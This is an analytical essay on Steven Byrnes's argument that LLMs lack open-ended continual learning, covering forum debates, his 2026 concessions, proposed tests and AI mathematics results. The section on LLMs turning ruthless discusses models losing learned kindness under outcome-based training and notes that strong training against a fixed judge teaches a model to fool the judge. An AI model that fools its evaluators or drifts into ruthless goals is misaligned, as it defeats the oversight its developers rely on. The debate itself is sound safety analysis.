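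4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible algorithm, including the teacher's. A real one can only settle on the nearest thing its own architecture is able to compute, and that won't be a different large-scale learning algorithm.
5. In practice, the only way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out. Engineers who do that are running the learning algorithm itself, and no longer imitating it.

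The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a small number of weight updates, so the dispute is about how many. He gives no limit, and several readers asked for one. One of them trained a small network to imitate a simple learning algorithm for 50 steps and reported that it kept learning until step 100. This is the right kind of test, though it is a toy case with a different kind of network. Byrnes has read several papers that claim to show more, but he complains that they don't distinguish between a student that has learned a good strategy from its teacher and one that has learned how to learn, which would find strategies its teacher never used.

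Byrnes also said his argument doesn't imply that LLMs are dumb or that they can't reach superintelligence, and he left open whether some other method could give them continual learning.

An obvious workaround is to let the model write notes, as Shah had suggested in 2021. Byrnes responded by turning his old linear algebra example into a proposed experiment. An LLM would be trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject in its context window, the text it can consult while answering. He predicts that it couldn't build on the subject. His reason is that the model has to interpret the textbooks and its own notes in one pass through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a token, and understanding eigenvectors requires having already absorbed matrices.

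A commenter replied that notes do more than store facts, because the model could condense what it had worked out into an explanation that its early layers can take in quickly, and then build on that. RL could train it to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes doubted that any text could achieve this, since the notes are just more textbook material. Nobody had run the experiment, which would be expensive, but it is one of the clearest proposed tests of his view.

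One critic agreed with Byrnes that a context window isn't enough, but said that reasoning this way had made his own predictions about LLMs worse. He now leaned toward betting that developers could get continual learning by periodically fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. This would count as continual learning by Byrnes's definition, since code would be updating the weights, so the five steps above don't apply to it. Byrnes predicts that a closed group of LLMs won't be able to keep inventing useful concepts and training them into themselves, but he has offered little argument for this, even though it concerns the method that developers are most likely to try. When a reader brought up a new system that seemed to do mathematics somewhat like this, Byrnes noted that it relied on the proof checker Lean to tell it which proofs were valid, whereas humans did mathematics long before proof checkers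 existed. He then left the discussion, saying that time would tell.

### If LLMs could do it, they would turn ruthless

Byrnes told Liron that even if he was wrong and LLMs did somehow gain open-ended learning, they would gain it through consequentialism and gradually become ruthless as well.

If millions of LLMs were sealed in a data center for the equivalent of a century and developed whole new sciences, they couldn't have done it by imitating human text about those sciences, because none existed. Some rule must have determined which new ideas went into the weights. If the rule was to keep whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects that errors would pile up until the system went badly wrong. If the rule was to keep what worked, the updates would depend on results, and over the years they would dilute what the models had learned from humans, including their kindness.

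This lets his safety conclusion hold even if his capability forecast is wrong. He expects ASI to come from a new paradigm, but he says in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that it would make little difference to the danger if it came from modified LLMs instead. He therefore has to predict the character of an ASI built from modified LLMs, which he believes is impossible, and he admitted that this was awkward.

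The main challenge to the fallback is that humans learn in an open-ended way and mostly don't become ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts built into the brain's reward function. Levoso asked why the values an LLM had picked up from people couldn't likewise guide what it learns next, though he thought developers would probably make such a system ruthless by accident. Another reader proposed repeating character training throughout the learning process, to keep teaching the model to behave according to a written description of good conduct.

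Byrnes called this an interesting idea but thought it would eventually stop working. Character training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest usually comes before honest behavior. The further a model drifts from that text, the less reason there is to expect this pattern to hold. Developers could have a second, frozen model judge its conduct instead, but strong training against a fixed judge teaches a model to fool the judge, and weak training might not correct the drift fast enough. Both problems are real, but neither argument includes an estimate of how fast the problem would develop. If the drift is slow enough for people to measure and correct, a model could learn a great deal before losing its trained character.

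## What he conceded in 2026, and what LLMs did that year

Byrnes kept most of his theory in 2026 but changed how he stated it. In the interview early that year, Liron noted that LLM agents were completing tasks that take a person several hours, perhaps as many as fourteen, and asked whether Byrnes had expected them to progress so quickly. Byrnes replied that he had never had a strong opinion, but he supposed that if forced to guess, he would have been surprised by how powerful LLMs had become. He hadn't installed Claude Code himself, but he believed the people who were impressed by it.

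This concession does little to weaken his theory, because he had published no forecast of how long a task an LLM could handle. But the theory did not help him foresee the coding agents. Others predicted better, and Byrnes said people should be impressed by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's predictions about LLMs.

### The word "plateau" and a deleted passage

In the same interview Byrnes dropped the word "plateau", because it implies that LLMs stop improving at everything. In June 2026 he added a note to the top of *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, calling the word "a poor choice born of sloppy thinking". He basically stood by the rest of the post.

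Byrnes compared LLMs to chess engines. The 2026 version of Stockfish easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version, with no plateau in sight, but chess engines aren't going to take over the world. Likewise, LLMs might keep getting better at some things and always be bad at others, and if those others are important enough, LLMs will never become transformative AI. Byrnes added that you could still call this a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would get stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

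The analogy shows that steady progress is compatible with a permanent limit, but it doesn't show where that limit is. A chess engine takes in positions and puts out moves, so it obviously can't answer questions about baseball. An LLM takes in and puts out text, which can express a proof, a business plan or the code for a new kind of AI. To make the same point about LLMs, Byrnes has to specify what they can't do however much they improve.

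He had once given a partial answer in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the 2022 opening post of his series on brain-like AGI. He wrote that some ingredients of such an AGI seemed "mostly or totally absent" from the most popular AI algorithms. His example was the ability to form a thought like "I'm going to the store", which combines an immediate action with predictions and a flexible plan, inside a world-model that can also handle causes and what-ifs. A commenter asked whether an LLM agent that plans in its chain of thought might qualify. Byrnes thanked the commenter and deleted the passage, probably in March 2026, when he shortened that part of the post. He said he still believed something like it, but that stating it precisely would take work and wasn't necessary for the post.

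So he didn't concede that LLMs have this ability. But the passage was one of his few public claims about a specific thing that current AI couldn't do. He replaced it with the claim that some existing algorithms share some features of brain-like AGI, but the whole package has yet to be invented. Because the new claim is about how algorithms are designed, nothing an LLM accomplishes can count against it.

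### What he still believed in June

When Byrnes announced the new wording on the forum LessWrong in late June, a commenter complained about a different ambiguity. Whenever Byrnes wrote that LLMs would fall short, the commenter had to work out whether he was including LLMs trained on a huge and varied set of RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The commenter thought this training was obviously the default path to AGI, so it hardly mattered whether LLMs in their original form could get there. They suggested that RL might grow from about 20% of training compute to 80% or 95%, with tasks that require long stretches of conceptual reasoning. To them, the main bottleneck seemed to be building enough environments, which has little to do with LLMs' limitations.

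Byrnes answered that by 2026 the term "LLM" included RLVR, so his claim covered LLMs with far more and better RLVR, as well as more data, more parameters and more computing time per answer. He accepted that this put him in disagreement with anyone who thought the right environments would produce an LLM that could take over the world. He also said he had never published a full case against such LLMs becoming a proper superintelligence, and didn't plan to.

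In that reply, Byrnes makes his position clear but doesn't defend it. The commenter's proposal is serious, because environments that reward long conceptual work would train the abilities that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack. His argument about continual learning is relevant, since a model that has learned good habits of inquiry in training still has to apply them with fixed weights afterwards, although a company can also keep training it.

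Another commenter asked whether LLMs might invent the better architecture themselves. Byrnes thinks LLMs are, and always will be, worse than humans at the kind of research needed to invent a new AI paradigm. As in 2023, he compared their help to that of tools like PyTorch. He expects humans to do most of the inventing, though he said that who did it made little difference to the technical safety problem.

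One reader accepted this as a description of the LLMs of 2026, but thought companies could progress fairly smoothly from them to dangerous AGI over several years. Another agreed with Byrnes that something was missing, but thought the best current models were already superhuman in important ways, so that filling in their weak spots would produce a weak superintelligence. If so, the missing ingredient Byrnes described might delay dangerous AI very little.

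In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, from early 2026, Byrnes expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less, and ended with "Shrug". He repeated the range in June 2026, saying that he assumed business as usual and thought loosely about historical analogies. He had given the same range in June 2025, so a year of rapid LLM progress hadn't shortened it. That is consistent with his view that LLMs won't do much of the inventing, but the estimate depends on that view. If LLMs greatly speed up research on algorithms, 5 to 25 years is probably too long.

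He was more definite about the outcome. When Liron pressed him for his probability of doom, he reluctantly picked 90%, with unspecified caveats. He compared himself to someone watching a film in which the hero is trapped with no visible way out, except that in real life he couldn't assume screenwriters would think of one. But he acknowledged that his trouble imagining a good outcome was partly a fact about him. It seems best to read the 90% as a statement of how worried he is, since he didn't derive it from anything or attach a date to it.

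Amodei had predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center", which Liron took to be perhaps two years away and probably less than five. Byrnes disagreed that LLMs could become one, if the phrase is taken literally. Humans have kept building new concepts on top of earlier ones since 30,000 BC, and he doesn't think LLMs can do that with context windows, scratch pads and the continual learning they have today. He also bet against AI taking 80% of salaried jobs within a few years, though not confidently. He expects catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment, because an AI that could do every human job would already belong to the next paradigm.

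### Scott Alexander on new paradigms

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander addressed people who are reassured by the idea that AGI needs a new paradigm, in the Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He granted, for the sake of argument, that LLMs can never be AGI, and asked how long the next big idea would take. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old, so he expected an equally big advance in about nine more years. He applied the same rule to modern deep learning, which was sixteen years old, and got about sixteen more years for an advance of that size.

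The rule also gives the chance of an earlier arrival. Alexander's numbers fit the usual formula, in which the chance of a new paradigm within t years, when the last one came a years ago, is

P = t / (t + a)

This reaches 25% after three years for a = 9, and about 25% after five years for a = 16. Alexander concluded that even people who want a new paradigm should assign a 25% chance to getting one in the next three to five years, which is about as soon as LLM enthusiasts expect AGI.

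This argument isn't aimed at Byrnes, who had written in 2023 that a failure of LLMs would be no comfort, and whose lower bound of five years is close to Alexander's early estimate. Depending on which advance one starts from, the same formula gives a 24% to 36% chance of a new paradigm within five years and a 61% to 74% chance within 25 years. These figures are only as reliable as the rule, which ignores everything about AI except the dates of two past advances, but they do show that Byrnes's range isn't especially conservative or alarmist.

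Alexander and Byrnes disagree mainly about where the new paradigm will come from. Alexander expects the large labs to keep scaling LLMs as long as that works. If it stops working, he expects them to try the alternatives they already have, and progress to continue from wherever LLMs left off. Extrapolating from LLMs could then give the right forecast even if LLMs fail. Byrnes is more worried about obscure research that doesn't improve LLMs. In the interview with Liron, he compared it to inventing a heat tile, which is useful for a spacecraft but not for an airplane. If he is right, LLM trends would give no warning of the new design.

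Some of Alexander's readers brought up Byrnes's argument about imitation and continual learning. One wrote on Astral Codex Ten that RLVR can't turn an imitation learner into a continual learner, which has to be trained that way from the start. Another thought the problem was the architecture rather than the order of training. Both arguments concern whether LLMs need replacing, and Alexander had already granted that they do.

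### The tests he proposed

A test of Byrnes's view has to distinguish figuring something out from already knowing how to do it. Byrnes had explained in forum comments a few years earlier why this is difficult. A person asked to imagine a purple colander falling out of an airplane can immediately answer simple questions about it without learning anything new, even though they have never seen such a thing. LLMs can do a great deal in this way, so a task that looks unfamiliar may not test learning at all. He suggested testing them on robot control, or on games unlike anything in the training data.

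In 2026 he proposed several more demanding tests:

- Byrnes spends a year inventing a complicated and strange programming language and puts none of it on the internet. He guesses that Claude Code would be worse at using it than he is.
- An LLM comes up with a major new mathematical concept, then plays with it for months and builds on it, while its weights stay fixed. He thinks an LLM might come up with the concept but couldn't do the rest.
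- A fast LLM gets a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practice, with no RL. He thinks it would be pretty bad at controlling the body.
- An AI writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. He wrote in early 2026 that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of this.
- Millions of LLMs spend thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. He doubts that they would invent new knowledge and keep building on it, as humans did.

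Nobody can run the sealed-box test as described, and Byrnes called it an insane example meant only to illustrate the deficiency. The programming language test is much more practical because a few people could design a language in private and compare an LLM's progress with a human's over several months.

By September 2026 an LLM had done very well at unfamiliar games, a test he had suggested earlier. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% when the testers let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next.

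The 37-point difference suggests that the model was working things out as it played and needed to retain what it had found, which is hard to explain if it already knew how to play. This weakens Byrnes's contrast between humans, who figure things out, and LLMs, which mostly know already. It doesn't contradict his main claim, because he accepts that LLMs can learn a limited amount in context, and the rules of a small game are much less to learn than a year's worth of a new programming language.

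### The proofs of August to November

Byrnes told Liron that LLMs struggle more the further they get into territory that no human has explored, no book describes and no company has bought training data for. He attributed their success at Olympiad mathematics to the similarity of new problems to old ones. People have published tens of thousands of Olympiad problems and there are only so many techniques, he said, so an LLM that has seen them all can try twenty approaches until one works. Liron thought such appeals to similarity had stopped being useful, because every proof in every field uses the same few rules of inference.

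In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had produced them for less than $2,000 each, and that OpenAI had released versions of the solutions for the proof checker Lean. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. The model's success rate would be 50% if OpenAI tried twenty problems in total, but only 1% if it tried a thousand.

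One of the ten results concerns a coloring puzzle. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of k colors, a large enough set must contain a triangle whose sides all have the same color. The model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than any exponential function of k. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime. Another result was the first example of a non-sofic group, which is roughly an algebraic structure that finite shufflings can't approximate. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the ten results extraordinarily impressive.

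These proofs are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's remarks on novelty. A model may well have assembled them from known techniques, but human experts knew those techniques too and had been stuck for years. If "similar to the training data" includes solutions that nobody had found, the phrase rules out little. The proofs don't contradict his claim about lasting learning, because each was a single piece of work. He had already allowed that an LLM might invent something on the scale of schemes, a concept that transformed algebraic geometry, if human knowledge was on the verge of it.

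Gowers still didn't think LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would produce a much bigger flood of results. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, came in November. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it says that all the interesting zeros lie on a single line. AI had earlier proved that these zeros lie at most 3/8 away from the line. Aaronson (2026) recounted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalized version of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

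This result comes closest to Byrnes's test of building on new ideas for months. At ten tokens a line, the code would run to 174 million tokens, almost certainly far more than the models could hold in context. They must have relied on stored work that they couldn't see all at once, and Byrnes doubts that notes can support this.

Lean makes this unusually easy, however. Once it has checked a lemma, a model can use the one-line statement without the proof, with no risk that the lemma is wrong. In most subjects, a reader has to understand notes to build on them. The length of the code also doesn't show whether it contains many new concepts that build on one another or a lot of routine checking. So the proof is real evidence against his view of notes, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't refute his broader claim about open-ended learning. The models also didn't face the sealed-box test, since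 they began with humanity's mathematics and Alpöge gave them a problem that humans had posed in the 19th century.

Byrnes could also repeat his warning from the interview against generalizing from coding. He said that companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialized data and RL environments, and that they work especially hard on coding. Mathematics has a similar advantage because a computer can check the answers. This is a good reason not to infer that LLMs are equally strong at running companies, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the proofs.

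People who do mathematics for a living had different views about what work AI left for them. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated in October that AI made him about 50% more productive. It could do in minutes what used to take him hours, but it was still pretty bad at some parts of the job. This fits Byrnes's comparison to PyTorch, though a tool that proves the Riemann hypothesis is very different from PyTorch. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urged mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of asking what will happen to it. His argument is about who should choose the direction of mathematics, so it isn't evidence that AI couldn't choose it.

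Byrnes made all the remarks tested here in June or earlier, before any of these proofs. On 4 December, two weeks after Aaronson wrote about the Riemann proof, Byrnes published the 2026 edition of *My AGI safety research*. His main threat model was still the one he had held since 2019, and he still described the brain's learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He had copied that part from the previous year's review with minor updates, so it shows that he hadn't changed his mind but gives no new argument.
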